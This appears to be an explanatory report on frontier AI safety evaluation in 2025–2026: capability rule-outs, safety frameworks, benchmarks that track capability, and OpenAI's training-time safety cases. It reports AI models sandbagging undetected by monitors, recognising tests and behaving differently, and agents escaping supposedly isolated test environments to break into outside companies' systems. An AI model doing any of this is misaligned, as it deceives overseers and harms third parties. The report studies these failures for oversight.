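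None of this proves that the conclusions were false. Stein-Perlman believes that Meta's model did lack dangerous cyber capabilities, even though Meta's reasoning was wrong. But the same reasoning would also have led Meta to clear a dangerous model. The companies may also have had better grounds for their conclusions than they published. A developer has good reason to keep some details of a biological test private, but it is harder to justify withholding the score that would have changed its conclusion.

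### When the claim moves to safeguards

During 2025, the companies began to stop claiming that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that year that their tests could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that many objections that would defeat a safety case based only on a model's inability to cause harm are less serious when the case also relies on oversight and other controls. The safety case then depends on those controls working.

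Stein-Perlman later reviewed these new claims. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for safety depended on blocking dangerous answers and preventing theft of the models. He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan for blocking answers, with decent evidence that it worked, though neither had made a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. He thought that the companies' claims about preventing theft either didn't extend to hacker groups or were doubtful. He believed Google DeepMind's claim, but thought the standard it had met was too low.

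The new claims were more cautious, since a company that wrongly assumes its model is dangerous only wastes money on safeguards. But they are harder to check in one respect, because outsiders with enough access can test whether a model has a capability but cannot safely test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

### The argument that safety frameworks imply too much confidence

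Each report applies the company's safety framework, a public policy that lists the capabilities the company watches for and what it will do if a model reaches them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, but it presents only their own views.

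Collman and colleagues' main point is that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that succeeds has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model failed for these testers with these prompts, and someone else may do better later. They point out that several frameworks nevertheless treat measured ability as actual ability, and show this by adding the missing words to the companies' sentences, so that models that "pose risks" become models that "we assess to" pose risks.

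A developer that accepts this point has to ask how often its tests miss a dangerous capability. None of the five frameworks addressed this adequately. OpenAI's original 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a false alarm, but Collman and colleagues found nothing in it that could detect a missed capability. The miss rate is unmeasured, as in the worked example in the first section, and here a miss can lead a company not to add safeguards that a model needs.

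Collman and colleagues also object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then treat the list as complete. Anthropic promised in its framework to make a compelling case that no danger it had left untested was substantial. In the same document, it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand it well enough. That may be an honest account of the state of the science, but it isn't evidence that the danger from persuasive AI is small.

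Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities, including the chance that a test misses something and the chance of disaster by a route nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues instead left "unacceptable risk" without a number in their template, because nobody could reliably measure it and they feared that a figure would suggest more rigour than the methods had. Collman and colleagues reply that even a rough guess is far more informative than no estimate, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different action from a 0.2% chance. Barrett and colleagues tried to produce numbers and found them very hard to justify, but thought that the attempt improved the safety case.

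Both sides have a point, and the effect of publishing a number depends largely on who reads it. A specialist who sees "2%, and here is why" can attack the reasons, but a journalist or a minister may remember only the 2%. That could create more false assurance than a vague statement would, especially if the company that chose the figure has a product to sell. Collman and colleagues expect critics to dispute the companies' numbers, and regard that as a benefit.

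Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but a defender of the frameworks could argue that a wide enough safety margin makes up for this. If a model can barely do exercises that a beginner finds easy, better prompts are unlikely to turn it into an expert. Under its framework, Anthropic applies this idea by checking for precursor capabilities, which a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing, and Collman and colleagues give the framework credit for that. The argument was probably a good one for early chatbots, but it is weak for a model that already matches experts on the test, as o3 did.

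### From High to Critical in 2026

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show how quickly the margin below a dangerous capability threshold can disappear. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

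In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It rated later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the company's first Critical model about seven months after its first High one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, which covers the weeks between those two announcements, reports that OpenAI still planned to update its framework.

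The evidence for the Critical rating was much better than the evidence usually given for ruling out a capability. Astra got a perfect score on a public test, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer. It could do so because Astra had the ability, which a few successes were enough to prove. Even a thousand failures could not have proved that the ability was absent.

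The earlier ratings may have been correct. GPT-5.6 Sol may well have been below the threshold, and Astra is a different model. A rule-out applies to one model with particular tools at a particular time, and it goes out of date when the developer trains a better model or a user finds a better way to use the old one. If someone heard in the spring that OpenAI's models were below Critical and planned a network's defences for the next two years on that basis, their information would have been out of date within a few months. A model rated below Critical could still do harm. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Astra was not among the models involved.

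Astra also undermined an assumption in the cyber template. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could deliberately hide their abilities in a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. The tests were designed to push the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found that Astra was generally less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Even so, the result makes it harder to rule out a capability in a model of this class, because a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it, and reading the model's written reasoning may not show the tester which.

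OpenAI's safety claim for Astra therefore had to rest on safeguards. The company judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automated filters and limits on access, would have to stop the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

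By November, OpenAI had released a model rated Critical for cybersecurity to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI built the model to find and exploit security flaws. The previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated only High. In the same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the company's means of managing risk as alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring, none of which depends on a model lacking dangerous capabilities.

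### What publication and thresholds achieved

The reports of 2024 and 2025 gave readers little assurance, but Stein-Perlman could find the missing step only because the companies had published them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists this kind of outside scrutiny among the benefits of publishing and calls for more openness where reporting is still limited.

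Outsiders could see that an argument was missing, but they mostly couldn't supply it themselves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often give outside evaluators limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can't reliably check whether the company's testers drew out the model's full capabilities. Publication therefore exposed weak reasoning but didn't establish whether the models were safe.

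The declared thresholds had more effect. OpenAI had described a Critical model years before it had one, which made it awkward to carry on as usual once a model met the description. It announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them, and before release. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and added monitoring that, Help Net Security reports, increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. The breach at Hugging Face was another reason for the delays, so the threshold doesn't fully explain them.

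OpenAI writes the framework and can rewrite it, so we can't conclude that the threshold left the company no choice. Collman and colleagues quote the 2023 version as requiring a Critical model to handle "all software projects", while the version that OpenAI applied to Astra requires only "many" well-defended systems. Under the old wording, OpenAI could probably have released Astra without calling it Critical. This change made the framework stricter, but a company under pressure could just as easily loosen a threshold.

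Even so, a public threshold that a company can change is better than a secret one. If OpenAI had stated in 2025 what score would make it treat o3 as dangerous, readers could have checked the model's score against that threshold and seen any later change to it. Stein-Perlman thinks this should be easy to do. It requires no new testing methods, and it would let a developer report that its tests had not found a capability without claiming that the model lacks it.

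## Safety benchmarks that measured capability

When developers say that a new model is safer than their last one, they often cite safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as truthfulness, fairness or resistance to misuse. But newer models tend to score higher on almost any test. A company could train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety when it had only made the model more capable.

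Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many sets of tests were poor indicators of capability or safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure one part of this problem. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Adam Scholl had used the same title for an earlier post, but they use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

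### One score for capability

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a single number can summarise most of the differences between models. To find it, Ren and colleagues rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and their variance was 1. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. If *B*₁ to *B*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, then

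capability score = *w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*₁₂

This number captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. For *n* models without ties, this is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on a safety benchmark, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. A correlation near zero would mean that a model's capability hardly helps predict its safety score, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

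Even two tests of the same skill don't correlate perfectly. Ren and colleagues point out that scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and they treated any correlation below 40% as low.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The table gives the main results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

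| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
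| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
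| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Researchers had often used TruthfulQA to study truthfulness and deception, but its scores correlate with capability about as strongly as scores on the two mathematics exams correlate with each other. A model can do well on it by knowing more, and a model that knows the truth can still deceive. ETHICS has a similar weakness, because a model can recognise the right thing to do without doing it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how models behave, and more capable models tended to do worse on them. The negative correlation for the biological weapons benchmark is close to automatic, because a model loses points for every correct answer and more capable models know more.

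With only 26 models, the results near the 40% line are uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 33.2% for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%, while the true value for TruthfulQA, measured at 81.2%, is unlikely to be below 60%. The real uncertainty is larger because some of the models are closely related, such as the two sizes of Llama-3.

A safety score can reflect capability by accident, as Ren and colleagues show with calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always reports 100%. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the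 result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A gets 0.24 and B gets 0.10, so B scores better despite its overconfidence because it is right more often. In chat models, Brier score results had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend a different measure, which uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy and would give A 0 and B 0.1. Its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

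A high correlation shows that a company could present a capability gain as a safety gain, but it doesn't show that any company did. Ren and colleagues give an example of one that did. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose context makes the right answer clear, which its designers meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported improvements on them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, and it may well have been an honest one, but it would still have misled a customer who read the result.

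### After 2024

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, and that researchers design safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. They also wanted companies to stop claiming improved safety unless safety had improved more than greater capability alone would explain.

Their numbers are dated because they tested models far weaker than those of 2026. They warned that researchers would have to recheck the correlations as training methods changed. The result for jailbreak resistance may have changed. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, Astra refused many more attempts to trick it into giving cyber help than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did. This runs against the 2024 pattern, though it is only one company's comparison of two models.

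More recent critics have asked whether safety tests resemble real danger. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined widely used sets of harmful requests and found that they rely too much on obviously sinister words, which real attackers have reason to avoid. A model could do well on these tests by refusing requests that contain such words and still help someone who asked for the same thing without them.

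*Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, widens the term to cover any case where current tests systematically overestimate a language model's safety. It describes five mechanisms that cause this and distinguishes them from the ordinary problem that real users ask different questions from testers. It combines the five into a Safety Washing Index, a rubric for auditing safety evaluations, and sets four formal requirements for the rubric's design.

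The evidence for the five mechanisms comes from other researchers' previously published results, and the paper's abstract reports no trial of the index itself. Until someone runs one, the index is best treated as a proposal. A useful trial would have several auditors score the same models independently, then check whether the models with the worst scores misbehaved more in use.

### What refusals and single messages miss

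Developers have begun to make similar criticisms. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* acknowledged that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Many of those tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports Anthropic's objection that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide. Such a model would also turn away people in crisis. Anthropic calls that "itself, a failure", according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company recommends counting both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, and Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives outside researchers the same advice.

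Another problem is that tests with one message and one answer can miss a harmful plan that only becomes clear over a whole conversation. In Anthropic's example, a user planning a romance scam says he is helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each of his questions sounds innocent. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

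Earlier Anthropic results on conversations about suicide and self-harm show how much this can matter. The table gives the share of cases in which each model responded appropriately.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

On single messages, Opus 4.1 scores only 1.4 points below Opus 4.5, a difference that a hospital choosing between them might reasonably have ignored. But a person in distress is likely to send more than one message, and in longer conversations the gap is 30 points. Length alone could account for a drop of this size, because every reply is another chance to fail. If each reply had an independent 97.2% chance of being appropriate, all 20 replies in a conversation would be appropriate only 57% of the time. The scenarios in the longer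 conversations may also have been harder.

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade these conversations, since people can't read them all. According to Kumari, Anthropic cautions that such a grader may favour long answers or models from its own company, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic wants developers to check AI graders against human experts and to publish their test settings and statistical uncertainty. Neither Kumari nor Ryan lists Ren and colleagues' test, which measures how closely a benchmark's scores correlate with capability, among Anthropic's recommendations.

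### Models that recognise the test

Making a test conversation longer doesn't improve the test if the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that the newest models they compared were the best at telling tests from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's models recognised a test and changed their behaviour in some scenarios, and that the company considers its methods for measuring this imperfect. Anthropic has started to build test scenarios from records of real work inside the company, but it doesn't intend to rely on realism alone.

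Evaluation awareness could also produce the correlation between capability and safety scores that Ren and colleagues looked for. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, and behave better when they spot one, their safety scores will rise with capability even if their behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. A real improvement in safety could produce the same correlation. Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, so nobody can say how much of the rise in safety scores is due to evaluation awareness.

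### How many failures a perfect score allows

Suppose a model passes 300 tests in a row. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* tests without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

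| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer can run three million automated tests, but probably not three million that need an expert's judgement. Whether 10,000 failures are tolerable also depends on how harmful each one is. It would be a disaster for a chatbot to give 10,000 people a method of suicide, but only a nuisance for it to give 10,000 clumsy answers.

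The limit holds only if the tests resemble use. Suppose a model never fails on single messages but fails in 5% of long conversations, which make up a fifth of its use. It will fail 10,000 times in a million uses, and no number of single-message tests will reveal it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is "very difficult" to learn much from test results about settings that were not tested. The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, Anthropic released Siren, a test that tempts models to use forbidden resources in deliberately weakened environments. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the resulting rates do not estimate how often the models would do this in everyday use.

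Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose their requests at random. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and tell others.

A measured failure rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, or one incident for every 47,000 transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three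 and one more, or one for every 120 million. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Even in the smaller set, a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the three incidents, if each took up one transcript.

The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, published in February, Anthropic described it as well aligned, with a rate of misbehaviour about as low as its predecessor's. The company didn't find the incident until August. A model with a low average rate of misbehaviour can still commit a serious break-in, so the average offers little reassurance about rare disasters.

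### What flawed benchmarks are still good for

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a property can still matter to safety even if it improves with capability. A chatbot that knows more pharmacology, for example, is less likely to poison someone who asks it for the right dose of a drug, and Anthropic counts such questions among those that a safety test can cover. Ren and colleagues partly agree, but they think such a property will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that scaling won't solve.

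This reply is right about narrow claims, such as that a new model recommends fewer dangerous doses than the old one. It fails when a company presents the same score as evidence that the model is safer overall, because a model that knows more chemistry is also more useful to someone planning a chemical attack. In Ren and colleagues' data, the models that did best on TruthfulQA tended to be the ones that knew most about weapons. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends tying each claim about a model's alignment to the level of evidence that supports it. A developer following this advice could say that Opus 4.1 handled 97.2% of single risky messages appropriately, but not that it was safe for people in crisis.

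Another defence is that once a flawed metric is public, people can criticise and replace it. Ren and colleagues did this with the Brier score. *Declare and Justify* (2024) would make such criticism easier by having developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that the tests resemble use. But a better metric doesn't always replace a worse one. In early work on how well image models cope with corrupted pictures, researchers proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Criticism may also come too late for people who have already acted on a score. TruthfulQA appeared in 2021, three years before Ren and colleagues published their analysis.

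Outside criticism helps even less when a developer has used the test to steer training. In the system card for Claude 4, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed that Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide that training. Anthropic doesn't say in the card when it would stop training, but nostalgebraist suspected that it would continue until a snapshot passed enough tests and then release that one. Any model released under such a rule will pass most of the tests, whether or not it is safe.

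A variation on the first section's example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that its model is dangerous and has a good test, which only 10% of dangerous models pass. It tests 20 snapshots and releases one that passes. If the results were independent, a dangerous model would have at least one passing snapshot 88% of the time, and a safe model almost always would. The chance that the released model is dangerous would then be 18%, barely below the original 20%. Real snapshots resemble each other, so repeated testing would raise a dangerous model's chance of passing by less than this, but training aimed at the test could raise it by more.

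A developer can't use a test to guide training if it doesn't have the test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The pilot covered only models the two companies had already released.

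## OpenAI's safety cases for training after the July 2026 breach

A developer testing an AI model's hacking skills can reasonably switch off the safeguards that would apply to ordinary users, to see the most the model can do, as long as the model can't reach anyone else's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment it believed was isolated. The isolation failed, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data.

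Inside OpenAI, the claim of isolation was a working assumption that seems to have rested mostly on the environment's design. OpenAI's testers relied on it, and Hugging Face unknowingly did too. OpenAI later wrote that the breach showed why it should not rely on closed environments alone to contain highly capable models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its assumption was false. According to its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

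Anthropic had written the same assumption into its test prompt, wrongly telling its Claude models that they had no internet access. Whoever wrote the prompt presumably believed it, the testers relied on it, and nobody noticed the faulty setup between April and July. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that Anthropic reported its models' break-ins after OpenAI had disclosed the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic could have searched its old transcripts for them months earlier.

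The mistaken claim about isolation also made the tests unreliable as evidence, and it led to an overconfident claim about the models. If a model breaks into a company's server while its instructions describe a simulation, it may be ignoring its limits or acting on false information, and the transcript may not show which. Anthropic nevertheless wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty setup and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose list of complaints the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

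Checking whether a test computer can reach the internet takes no new science, so these failures look more like the Nimrod's dry bay, where fuel could reach a hot duct, than like the unsolved problem of measuring what a model will do. But isolation failed at OpenAI again on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access, even though the company had spent part of the summer tightening its research environments. Unlike leaking fuel, a model that is good at finding flaws in computer systems may search for and find one in its own enclosure.

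### What OpenAI asked for in September

On 28 September, eight days after that second failure, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for the arguments it thought a developer should make before continuing to train a model. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but did not say who would require it.

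Earlier safety cases for AI mostly argued that a model was safe to release. The July breach happened during testing, so a safety case written for release would have come too late to prevent it. Making the case earlier, for training, is a sensible response.

OpenAI hoped that the documentation would eventually amount to safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The company proposed to write down its reasoning now, without claiming that it would qualify as a safety case.

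Some of the guidelines, as thezvi outlines them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, deal with how people decide. Staff would hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that a run has gone wrong and record their objections. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. The developer would set out the remaining risks, investigate any incident and publish its findings. A pre-mortem is a reasonable answer to Nancy Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, since it gives someone the job of explaining how the run could fail. Nobody seems to have had that job on the Nimrod. But all three approvers work for the company, and thezvi would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto.

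He also objected that developers might treat a list of known risks as complete, a concern Collman and colleagues also had about the companies' safety frameworks, and that a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even when something stops it. He thought a company that followed all the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice, but that the result still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

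The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover neither the use of a model inside the company nor its release. It also reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set specific thresholds that would block a training run. Thresholds matter more than the other measures, because a developer can hold every meeting and complete every review without having decided what result would make it stop. It could then give the impression that its work was complete, as BAE did with the Nimrod.

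### From "north star" to "introduced"

On 18 November, 51 days after the guidelines appeared, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced "new processes such as safety cases" and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The September guidelines had described a safety case as something to work towards.

The company probably had not solved the underlying problem in seven weeks. On 3 December it still described measuring alignment as difficult, because it wants to know how models will behave in far more situations than it can test. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on that statement, lists the three sources of evidence OpenAI uses: fixed tests, observation of models at work, and audits in which AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that fixed tests cover only known risks, and that the results of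 an audit depend on the auditor's methods and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use.

More likely, OpenAI had started to call its internal documentation "safety cases". Its own staff may know what the term means there, but a customer or official who knows safety cases from aviation or nuclear power could easily take the November statement to mean that OpenAI had reached the standard it had called aspirational in September. That would be false assurance, even though OpenAI had said nothing untrue about its processes.

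It is also unclear what evidence such a safety case must contain. "Stronger evidence" doesn't specify how strong. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company, when a model in development reaches a Critical threshold, to "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development as well as at release, but "sufficiently" leaves the same question open. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case, by contrast, had a numerical target to meet. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September the company argued that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which suggests that developers don't yet have such definitions.

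Without a fixed standard, much depends on who judges the evidence. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release, but that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. An outsider can't tell from this when the group must be involved.

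### Who else can read them

OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these safety cases, so outsiders cannot critique one in detail as the six reviewers did with Google DeepMind's. Some outside review has begun, however. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work with the company's internal systems.

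The terms of Transluce's agreement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explicitly include safety case documentation. The first engagement lasts six weeks and examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which is a narrower task than judging whether a safety case succeeds. Transluce also can't publicly share results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Since OpenAI's September guidelines concern models still in training, this restriction could keep the most important findings from the public.

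Apollo's assessment comes closer to testing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months on four claims:

- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it while working inside the company;
- people could detect the reasoning behind it.

If all four claims were true, they would make a good argument that a model is not secretly working against its developer. The second and third are claims that something has not happened, so the evidence for them is only as good as the search for it.

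Apollo will publish its conclusions and say which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

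METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself describes this search as less extensive than the assessment METR had proposed. The article also reports that two METR staff members and a third researcher had a total of six days on site for the earlier outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

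In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

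Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, so they are not neutral witnesses. But they had been closely involved in METR's investigation and knew how much access the outsiders had. thezvi's more basic criticism is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

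These arrangements are still better than those for the Nimrod, because OpenAI's assessors want to read more than the company will show them, whereas QinetiQ didn't read BAE's reports even though it could have.

### What stopped the training runs

If safety cases constrain developers, they should sometimes change what developers do. OpenAI made three decisions to its own disadvantage in August and September 2026, and gave reasons for each.

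| Decision | Reason given | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, with the largest planned run held for longer (August) | The Hugging Face breach, and early signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities | An incident and a capability test |
| 11-day pause in training and evaluating the most capable models (September) | A model in training had got past its internet restrictions | An incident |
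| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests | Internal tests |

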